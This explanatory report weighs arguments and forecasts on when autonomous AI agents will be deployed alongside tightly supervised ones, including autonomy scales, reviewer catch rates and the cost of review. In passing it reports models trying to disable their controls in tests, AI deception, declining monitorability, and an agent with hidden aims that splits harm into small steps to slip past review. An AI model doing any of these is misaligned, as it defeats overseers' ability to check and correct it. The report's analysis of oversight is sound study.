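# Whether and when more autonomous AI systems will be deployed alongside tightly supervised ones

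## What counts as more autonomous, tightly supervised and deployed

AI systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can edit files, run programs, send messages, fill in web forms and pay for goods if they have suitable tools. Some wait for a person to approve each action, while others work for hours without anyone checking the individual steps. People already use both kinds, but it is unclear how soon the second will be common alongside the first, in which fields, and how far people will relax supervision.

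"Will AI become autonomous?" is too vague to settle a disagreement between forecasters, because the same evidence supports a yes under one definition of "autonomous" and a no under another. Software that changes code without asking first is already on sale, but software that holds a budget and picks its own aims may be a long way off.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and that the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that a system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. A fixed script of model calls that books a trip unaided would fit OpenAI's definition better than Anthropic's. Autonomy also comes in degrees. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on large AI developers,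 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". A forecast therefore has to specify a degree of autonomy, a field and a kind of use.

### Agent, autonomy and supervision

From here on, "agent" means an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's model Claude, uses a similar working definition. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving.

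Researchers disagree about what determines an AI system's autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision about the extent to which an agent operates without its user. Anthropic describes it as a joint product of the model, the user and the product. An auditor could determine the level from the design under the first view, but would need someone to observe the system in use under the second, since two customers can run the same software very differently. The second view is safer for judging forecasts, though it requires data that few outsiders have.

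The first definition, from Feng and colleagues, also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so a program that constantly consults a second program would count as closely involved with its user even if no person took part. Here, supervision means any arrangement by which people can approve, watch, interrupt or review what a system does. The tightest common form is per-action approval, under which a person must accept each action before the system carries it out. Automatic review, in which a second program checks each proposed action and blocks those it classes as harmful, may be a good safeguard, but it isn't per-action approval because no person accepts each action.

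Autonomy also differs from reach, which is how much an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs unobserved in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous but can affect almost nothing. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give public-sector examples of high autonomy with low reach and of the reverse. One agent scans new legislation and posts briefings unattended but cannot alter any record. Another can update official records or send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. Safin and Balta argue that designers have to trade autonomy off against reach, because higher autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes. They outline this trade-off but do not measure it.

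### What a system can do, may do and is left to do

Capability tests measure what an AI system can do, not what a company's rules allow or what users actually let it do. News coverage often treats test results as evidence of what users let the system do.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguishes what an AI system can do from what it is allowed to do, just as an employee may be able to do a job but still need a signature first. The paper describes two of the company's systems. The first finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, traces their causes and starts repair jobs. Zheng and colleagues rate it capable of pursuing an open-ended goal alone, but the company supervises it because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt the data systems downstream. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year.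 It could carry out multi-step tasks, but the company lets it only advise because a wrong choice of equipment cannot be undone after installation in a well.

How much autonomy people use can vary while capability and permission stay fixed. Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 show that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let all actions run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

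Researchers disagree about how tightly a system's capability limits what it may be permitted to do. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, capability sets the upper limit on permission, so a system that can only advise may not act. Feng and colleagues hold that a fairly weak agent can work alone if the task is simple and well bounded. Ordinary automation supports their view, since many simple scripts delete old files every night without anyone's approval.

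### One bug, five roles

Feng and colleagues sort agents by what the user still has to do. Suppose an online shop's code adds sales tax twice to some orders. Somebody has to find the error, fix it, test the fix and release it to the live site.

At the lowest of the five levels, the user is the operator. A programmer working at this level runs the whole job: she reads the complaints, decides which file to open and writes the fix. The agent summarises a log when she clicks a button and suggests the next line of code, which takes effect only if she accepts it.

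When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She handles the tax rules herself and gives the tests to the agent. They work in parallel. She can see everything the agent produces and can rewrite its work or take over at any moment.

A consultant has less control. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her for knowledge or preferences, such as whether the company rounds tax per item or per order, and whether the fix should also cover last month's invoices. She can pause the agent and request changes by message, but may not be able to edit its work directly.

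As an approver, she lists in advance which actions need her consent, such as releasing the fix to the live site. The agent shows her its plan without inviting comment, then finds the bug, fixes it and runs the tests. It contacts her only if it lacks a password, gets stuck or reaches the release, and she answers yes or no.

As an observer, she learns from the activity log that the agent has found the bug, fixed it and released the fix. If the first release failed, the agent tried another approach. She cannot advise the agent or redirect it. Her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

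The name "approver" can mislead, because an approver in this scheme does not approve each action. A system that needs approval for every action sits lower, near the operator level. Descriptions of the top level also differ. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch, while Safin and Balta describe the observer as someone who monitors "and can intervene". A claim that a product runs at "level 5" could therefore refer to either version.

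Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy, which could support certificates that cap it. Testers first run the agent on tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen pass mark, they allow approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. But how much help an agent needs depends largely on its capability. A highly capable agent that its developer built to ask before every step could pass the first round only if the testers switched off the asking, which is what makes it less autonomous.

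Zheng and colleagues' scale avoids that difficulty because it concerns only permission. It has five levels. At "hands on" (A1), a person calls the system for one bounded task. At "instructions on" (A2), the system only advises, and at "eyes on" (A3), it acts under supervision. At "mind on" (A4), people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps. At "mind off" (A5), they set policy, and the system makes operating decisions within it. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of permission. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Their view reflects an industry where mistakes can injure people, and it may not apply well to software firms.

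### Before, during and after an action

People can supervise an action before it happens, while it runs or after it ends, and Claude Code has settings that suit each. Approval beforehand can be a checkpoint, where the agent pauses at a fixed step regardless of what it has produced. Safin and Balta distinguish this from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop and hand over to a person. Escalation saves people a great deal of time but fails when the agent is confident and wrong.

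To monitor an agent while it works, people need to see what it is doing and be able to stop it, and not every product allows both. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information available by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Ten gave users detailed traces of their actions, and five let users watch critical actions live.

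Reviewing an AI system's actions afterwards helps only to the extent that their effects can be undone. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, separate from whether the oversight design requires a person to approve it. A caseworker can amend a draft note, but withdrawing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Zheng and colleagues contrast a change saved to a code repository, which a programmer can reverse, with a command to an industrial chemical process. They class their drilling-data system's repairs as reversible, yet warn of "silent data-quality regressions", which cannot be reversed until someone notices them. With the double-tax bug, restoring the old code may take a minute, but the shop cannot recall e-mails that have already told customers the wrong total.

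In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, Claude classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take about eight that cannot be undone.

### Deployed, and alongside what?

"Deployed" often means "released to customers". Staufer and colleagues leave company-internal products out of their index, which is sensible for a survey of public documents. California law also distinguishes deployment from internal use. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and must separately describe how they manage catastrophic risks from a model's internal use, including the risk that it gets around oversight.

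Internal use has to count as deployment for the question of autonomy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed a model that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation but that the company had no plans to release. A count of public products would miss that model. "Deployed" therefore covers any system that people use for real work, inside or outside the company that built it, but not one that runs only in tests.

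More and less autonomous systems can then coexist in three senses. The first is as two modes of one product. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at the operator level and the same product's "deep research" mode anywhere from consultant to observer. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically when data change can work without it.

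In the second sense, the two systems are separate products in the same field. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser Comet both carry out tasks on websites. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet proceeded on its own once started. A shopper could choose between them, so competition would partly decide which approach spread.

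In the third sense, one developer has two models, and the stronger one may be more restricted. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, calling Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous." Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards. It later offered one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reports that by November 2026, people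 at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Restricted access doesn't guarantee tight supervision. It limits who may use a model, but those people may approve each action or leave the model to work unattended. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Three thresholds

Five levels are too many for most forecasts, and the published scales do not quite agree, so this section uses three broader thresholds. At the first, a system acts without approval for each action, though a person can watch and interrupt it. At the second, it works on an assigned goal for days or longer, and people see only results and exceptions. At the third, it chooses its own goals or controls money, computing resources or legal authority, and no person routinely overrules it.

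| Threshold | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Nearest level in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | Collaborator, consultant or approver | A3, where actions run without explicit approval |
| Second | Approver or observer | A4 |
| Third | None: even the observer's agent starts from a user's request | A5 in part: people still write the policy |

A threshold counts as passed in a field once people there use more autonomous systems for ordinary work rather than trials. Measuring how common that use is requires a separate figure. Supervised systems may remain in use alongside the more autonomous ones indefinitely.

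The best evidence for the first threshold is a log showing what share of actions ran without a person's acceptance, together with a working stop control. Default settings are weaker evidence because users can change them, but they do show what a developer regards as normal. In programming, that norm has already changed. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, the default still required approval for every file write and command. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed automatic review as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. A system still counts as supervised by this measure if its user clicks "accept" without reading, even if the click provides little oversight.

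Showing that a system meets the second threshold requires its start and end times, the goal it was assigned, and a count of the human contacts in between. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, reports that the model did ambiguous engineering work for days in the company's testing, but this is a claim about what the model can do and is not enough. A long time horizon is not enough either. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. As Anthropic notes, that number describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may run for much less time. A system could finish a week's worth of human work in an afternoon while a programmer watches, and still fall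 far short of the second threshold.

For the third, the evidence is mostly outside the software, in bank mandates, contracts, server permissions and statutes, and in a record of decisions that stood without a person's consent. Activity that looks independent may not qualify. Anthropic found agents trading cryptocurrency for profit among the most autonomous groups of actions in its sample, but it could not tell whether the trades were real. Even real trades would not be enough evidence if the owner set the limits each morning and regularly reversed the agent's decisions.

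## Arguments for early autonomy, for lasting supervision and for a mixture

Writers who expect early autonomy mostly argue from cost and competition, and their arguments apply to the first two thresholds. Those who want lasting supervision worry more about systems that set their own goals or escape control, which concerns the third. The two groups therefore contradict each other less often than their papers' titles suggest, but they do disagree about what a human check costs and how often it works.

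### Checking takes time

The simplest argument for early autonomy is that people need time to check an action, and AI systems get faster while people don't. If both are true, checking takes up a growing share of the time spent on every job, and the gain from dropping it grows with each new model.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, supports this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The same is true of slower work. If an agent needs ten minutes to fix a bug and a programmer needs one minute to check the fix, checking takes about 9% of the total time. If a new model writes the fix in one minute,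 checking takes half the time, and if the next one needs six seconds, checking takes about 91%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that speed matters this much. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that few real tasks need superhuman speed. Nuclear reactor control does, but engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole system. A company with a month to file its tax return gains little from an agent that finishes in four seconds. But checking an agent's work costs just as much in wages when there is no hurry, and AI systems can take more actions than the available people can check. Gwern gives the example of the US Air Force, which found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

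Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the argument. They think that requiring human approval of every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the approver either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. Although they are among the best-known defenders of the view that people will stay in control of AI, they don't defend per-action approval as a general rule. The first threshold is therefore the least contested of the three.

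A person in the loop can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 the human partner's errors, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favorable case for this argument, though, because the rules never change and a lost game harms nobody outside it. Gwern also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that a human pilot makes flying safer on balance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

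### Results sell better than advice

A second commercial argument would hold even if checking were free. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could stay a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Gwern replies that people want to be at their destination and directions are only a substitute for that, so if an agent and a tool are about equally good, customers will pay more for the agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to a book on AI risk, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and they make business sense.

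Gwern adds a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act and just give advice, and that it does better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should hold back and enough time to make up for its early mistakes. Those assumptions are reasonable for choosing which video to recommend next, but they fail for choosing equipment for an oil well, where one exploratory mistake may cost more than the agent would ever save.

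Gwern also makes the bolder claim that agency makes AI systems more intelligent, because a program learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, which parts of an image to examine and how long to compute. Even if that is right, it has little bearing on supervision, because none of those choices requires authority over anything outside the program. For example, a model could select all its own training data while a person approved every e-mail it sent.

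Buyers may still have reasons to prefer the tool. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. This makes the argument hard to refute, since constant pressure is consistent with agents arriving at any date. The argument is more useful for predicting where autonomy will come first, which is where those obstacles are weakest. Programming fits that prediction, because mistakes in code are often reversible, nobody needs a license to write it, and automatic review is already a default.

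### Competition between firms and between states

Competition may push companies to give AI systems more autonomy even when their managers would rather keep people in charge. If AI systems come to make faster and better decisions than people about investment, supplies and pricing, firms that let them decide will take business from firms that check each decision, and the cautious firms will have to copy their rivals or shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Gradual Disempowerment* that strict human oversight could make a company uncompetitive, and that people could lose control of the economy through such competition without any AI system seizing power.

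Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. An AI system can work without rest, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power, whereas each new human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll contributions and follow safety rules for human staff but have few equivalent obligations for software. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. This loss of skills matters most for supervision, because an accounting firm that hires no juniors this year will have fewer seniors in ten years who can tell whether an AI agent's accounts are right.

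Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, some inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development has all three, since companies release many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that few people use. If versions that need less supervision spread faster, autonomy will increase even if nobody plans it.

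However, people select AI systems, and they can select for good behavior, as dog breeders do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that the incentives to be careful, which come from markets, liability law and regulation, look weaker in AI than in most industries, and that competition can weaken them further by making speed more valuable. Many companies might prefer lower risk but not want to be the only one to slow down.

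Hendrycks' side can also reply that buyers can only select on what they observe. If an agent saved its owner $200 a day and failed disastrously once in 10,000 days, most owners would use it for years, see nothing wrong, and conclude that a rival company with human checkers was wasting its money. Markets are good at removing products that fail every week but much worse at removing ones that fail this rarely.

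The competition argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues share with other writers of such scenarios. If agents stopped improving while they still made frequent mistakes, firms with human checkers would have the advantage. A larger weakness for forecasting is that the argument gives a direction but no timescale. A firm could feel the pressure for two years or for thirty before giving in.

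States face a similar problem, but the pressure comes from a rival's army rather than a rival's prices. Gwern recounts that the US military repeatedly promised to keep a person in the decision loop for drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Yet rivalry doesn't always force a state to deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of two states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. This result concerns idealized states, and it is less reassuring for bitter, closely matched rivals.

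### Rare errors and unwanted aims

The most practical reason to keep people involved is that an agent that usually performs well can still cause rare, ruinous losses. Suppose an agent earns $1 per action, but one action in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million. Over 10,000 actions, its owner would earn about $10,000 and expect to lose $1 million. If a person would stop enough of those losses, supervision is worthwhile even though almost every approval changes nothing.

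*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a nuclear false alarm from around 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the error. But those officers had one alarm to check and independent evidence to check it against, while someone approving an agent's four-hundredth file change of the day has neither. In one experiment, reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions. One reply is that the catch rate depends on how the work is arranged, and that reviewers who see five requests a day, with the evidence attached, may do far better than reviewers who see five hundred.

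Unwanted aims are a different problem from mistakes because the harm they cause would follow a pattern. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues, roughly, that AI systems that learn from data have already shown deception and other behavior their developers did not want, and that current training methods and company safeguards don't reliably remove it. Because a system that could set its own goals might act on such tendencies, the paper concludes that people must be able to step in. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which leading models tried to disable the controls on them after testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. These tests show that the behavior is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

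The same paper cites a count by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 from February 2023. This adds little evidence because the OECD counted incidents reported in the news media, and both the use of AI and press interest in it grew enormously over the same period.

In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This strengthens the case for supervision, because developers have less assurance about what a model will do, but it also helps the case for early autonomy, because it suggests that supervisors will catch less. A capable model with unwanted aims would be the hardest to supervise. Gwern passes on a related worry that when a system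 only gives advice, the summary a person reads before approving a plan may leave out the plan's main drawback.

A defender of supervision can answer that approval is not the only safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers control which code an agent can use at every level below full autonomy and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. These limits still work when the person reading the summary has been fooled. They work less well for an agent that can write and run code of its own choosing, and Mitchell and colleagues do not want developers to build such agents.

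Their case rests on a review of how benefits and risks change as a system becomes more autonomous, considered for each of 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security rise with autonomy, and that helpfulness and efficiency may rise too. They drew on product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news articles, so the review offers plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure the size of the risks.

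Adewumi and colleagues object only to the third threshold, at which a system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They say they are not against autonomous AI short of that, and they leave the form of oversight to the developers in each field. They also reject any time limit on their position, because some of their reasons would still hold if the technology improved. For example, people don't agree on which ethical goals such a system should have.

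Mitchell and colleagues' position is harder to classify because they define the highest level of autonomy in two ways. Their table includes any model that creates and runs new code, which would cover the ordinary programming agents that millions of people now use. By that definition, the industry has already disregarded their advice. Their text uses a narrower definition, code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed-off part of a computer.

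Both papers argue about what developers should do, but a forecast is about what they will do. Adewumi and colleagues consider the objection that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up social progress. They answer that removing people would leave them without a meaningful contribution and reduce their control over their own lives. That may be a good reason to keep people involved, but a company losing customers to a faster rival might not act on it. These arguments will affect when full autonomy arrives mainly if legislators, insurers or customers adopt them.

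### Who pays for the mistakes

Where the law makes whoever deploys an AI system pay for the harm it does, the deployer has a self-interested reason to have somebody catch its mistakes, especially where a single mistake is expensive. Medicine is the usual example. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

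This works when a victim can identify the harm and the defendant can afford to pay for it. A small company whose agent takes down a power grid would go bankrupt before it could compensate everyone. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that society devotes far fewer resources to such large-scale risks than to well-documented harms like bad medical advice from chatbots, and that the AI market, which puts capabilities first, is unlikely to correct this. Liability should have more effect in ordinary office work, where the person harmed is usually a customer with a contract. Even there, a company may respond by having someone sign off on the agent's work without reading it carefully, because that is cheaper than a proper review.

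### Slow adoption and bounded services

Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader reason for expecting people to stay in control. AI affects society when organizations use it, and before a new capability is widely used, companies have to build products, workers have to change their habits, and institutions and laws have to adapt. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to go through this. People therefore have time to install controls, and many of the limits on what AI systems can do are outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. In 2025, when forecasters who expected faster change asked them what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would look pretty much like 2025.

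They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The same essay reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began choosing the model automatically. Much of the delay seems to have come from people ignoring the menu for choosing a model. If so, changing a default setting can bring about in weeks adoption that would otherwise take years, and whether an agent asks for approval is also a default setting.

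Slow adoption doesn't guarantee control either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from everything before it, so gradual arrival doesn't prove that AI will resemble electricity. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, since they fear a gradual loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly answer that gradual change at least gives people a chance to notice and respond, but this preserves control only if people do respond.

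The argument is weakest where the steps between invention and use are missing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational adoption. Similarly, an AI company that uses its own model internally has no customer to persuade or sales contract to negotiate, and its staff are the people most used to working with agents. Kapoor and Narayanan say in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves, although they still expect outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence.

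Narayanan and Kapoor describe forms of "control" that range from alignment at one extreme to approval of every decision at the other. In between, they list auditing, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI in such ways. An agent under these four controls could still run for days without consulting anyone. Their forecast is therefore compatible with both the first and the second threshold, and would be wrong only if the third became common.

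Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, holds that nobody needs to build general autonomous agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and a definite end. People combine the services to get what they want. Since some services can help develop new ones, the collection could eventually cover everything a general agent could do. If he is right, people can have very capable AI without giving any system long-term goals of its own.

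A drawback of Drexler's design is that someone has to connect the services, and that person's speed then limits the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. A company can remove this bottleneck by letting each service call the next, but the resulting chain may pursue a goal for a week even though each service stops after a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of end-to-end automation "an ever-present temptation". Even then, Drexler's design keeps one advantage, because the company can put a spending limit, a log or a stop button at every handover between services.

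### When a review is worth its cost

Much of the disagreement so far comes from treating all actions alike. Actions differ enormously in how much harm they can do, while a quick look at one costs about as much as a quick look at another. That suggests reviewing some actions and letting the rest go through, and a little arithmetic gives a rule for which. Let p be the chance that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing the action pays when

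p × L × d > c

This example uses the experimental catch rate of 13.6%, and its other inputs are illustrative. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a person paid $100 an hour takes ten seconds to review each action, which costs about $0.28. If a harmful action costs $5,000, a review is worth 0.0001 × $5,000 × 0.136, or about $0.07, so the company loses about $0.21 on each one. If a harmful action costs $1 million, a review is worth $13.60. Reviews break even when a harmful action costs about $20,600.

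| Inputs | Cost of a review | Worth if the loss is $5,000 | Worth if the loss is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.28 | $0.07 | $13.60 |
| Harm in 1 action in 1,000 | $0.28 | $0.68 | $136.00 |
| Harm in 1 action in 1 million | $0.28 | Less than $0.01 | $0.14 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | $0.28 | $0.30 | $60.00 |
| Review takes ten minutes, same catch rate | $16.67 | $0.07 | $13.60 |

Safer models weaken the case for review. If a harmful action causes a loss of $1 million, review costs more than it saves once fewer than about one action in 486,000 is harmful. But it is hard to establish that a model is that safe. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 500,000, a tester would have to watch about 1.5 million actions without seeing a harmful one, in conditions that resemble real use. A company that has seen no harm in the last 20,000 actions does not have nearly enough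 evidence to justify removing its reviewers.

More actions are worth checking if the reviewer catches more of the harmful ones. At a loss of $5,000, the reviewer has to catch 56% of harmful actions to earn back the 28 cents that a ten-second review costs. People catch more when they take longer, but longer reviews cost more. A ten-minute review costs $16.67, which is too much even for an action that could lose $1 million if the reviewer still catches only 13.6%, but is worthwhile if the extra time raises the catch rate above 17%. Waiting for the reviewer also adds to the cost. If an agent sits idle for half an hour until its user comes back from lunch, and idle time costs $30 an hour, the delay adds $15 to a ten-second review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review is then worthwhile only in the row of the table where harm is ten times as common and the loss is $1 million.

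The formula omits the cost of false alarms. Nearly all actions are harmless, so even if a reviewer wrongly blocks only one in a hundred of them, most of the blocked actions will be good work. If each wrong refusal costs $5, false alarms add about five cents to the average cost of a review, nearly as much as reviewing a $5,000 action was worth.

The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a day, about eight of them irreversible. Suppose a harmful action could cost $1 million if it is irreversible and $5,000 otherwise. Reviewing all 1,000 actions costs $280 and prevents expected losses of about $176, so the company ends up about $104 worse off than with no review. Reviewing only the eight irreversible actions costs $2.24 and prevents expected losses of about $109, so on these assumptions selective review is better for the company than reviewing everything or nothing.

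Automatic review can help select which actions a person checks. Suppose a program flags 1% of all actions, including half of the harmful ones. Harm is then 50 times as common among flagged actions as among all actions, at one in 200, and about half as common among unflagged ones. Human review of a flagged $5,000 action is worth $3.40. The reviewer sees ten requests a day instead of a thousand, which may also make her more attentive.

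Mixed supervision assumes that somebody can sort the actions in advance, and a critic will say that nobody can. A disaster may consist of 50 small steps, each of which looks minor and reversible. An agent with unwanted aims would have reason to arrange it that way, and then d would be lowest for the actions where L is highest. So it is safer to limit the loss than to estimate it. If an agent's bank account holds $5,000, its payments can't lose more than that, however it divides them up. This leads directly to Safin and Balta's trade-off between autonomy and reach, in which a company that lowers L can drop the review. Driverless cars are a physical example of this trade-off, since they operate without a driver's approval but only in places their operators have chosen.

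An action may not be worth taking even when reviewing it is worthwhile. In the $1 million case, the expected loss without review is $100 per action, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% reduces it to $86.40. The company should forbid the action unless it brings in more than $86.40 plus the cost of the review.

Companies will also use their own L, which may be smaller than society's. Suppose a harmful action does $100,000 of damage but the company that deployed the agent pays only a tenth of it. A review is then worth $1.36 to society, well above its cost, but only $0.14 to the company, so the company skips it. Stricter liability would change that decision without any rule about approvals.

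The formula works best for the first threshold, where the unit is a single action with a price on it. For the second, the unit is an entire assignment. A reviewer who sees only the result can find harm only after it has happened, so d should count only the harm she can still undo. At the third threshold, L may have no upper limit, because an agent with lasting control over money, computing or legal authority could use that control to prevent anyone from correcting it later. If a company can't put an upper limit on the loss, it can't calculate what a review is worth.

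## Published forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Expert panels, scenario writers and AI companies have published forecasts with dates, whereas arguments from cost, competition and risk indicate only a direction. Enough of those dates have passed to compare some forecasts with what happened. Nearly all the forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, and very few are about what people will let them do without approval, so working out which of the three thresholds each forecast is relevant to takes some care.

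### Questions about ability and questions about permission

Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* is a typical question from a public forecasting site. The full wording specifies one developer, Anthropic, and one set of test tasks, METR's, so the question could resolve without any change in how customers use AI. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that "can do any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", only much faster and more cheaply. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.

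The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, uses a more exact definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's eighth wave, defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The definition doesn't require the system to work unsupervised, so a bank could own one and still have an employee sign off every loan.

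Some forecasting questions don't distinguish autonomous work from assistance. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. LEAP's question would have the same answer if Claude had worked alone from the start.

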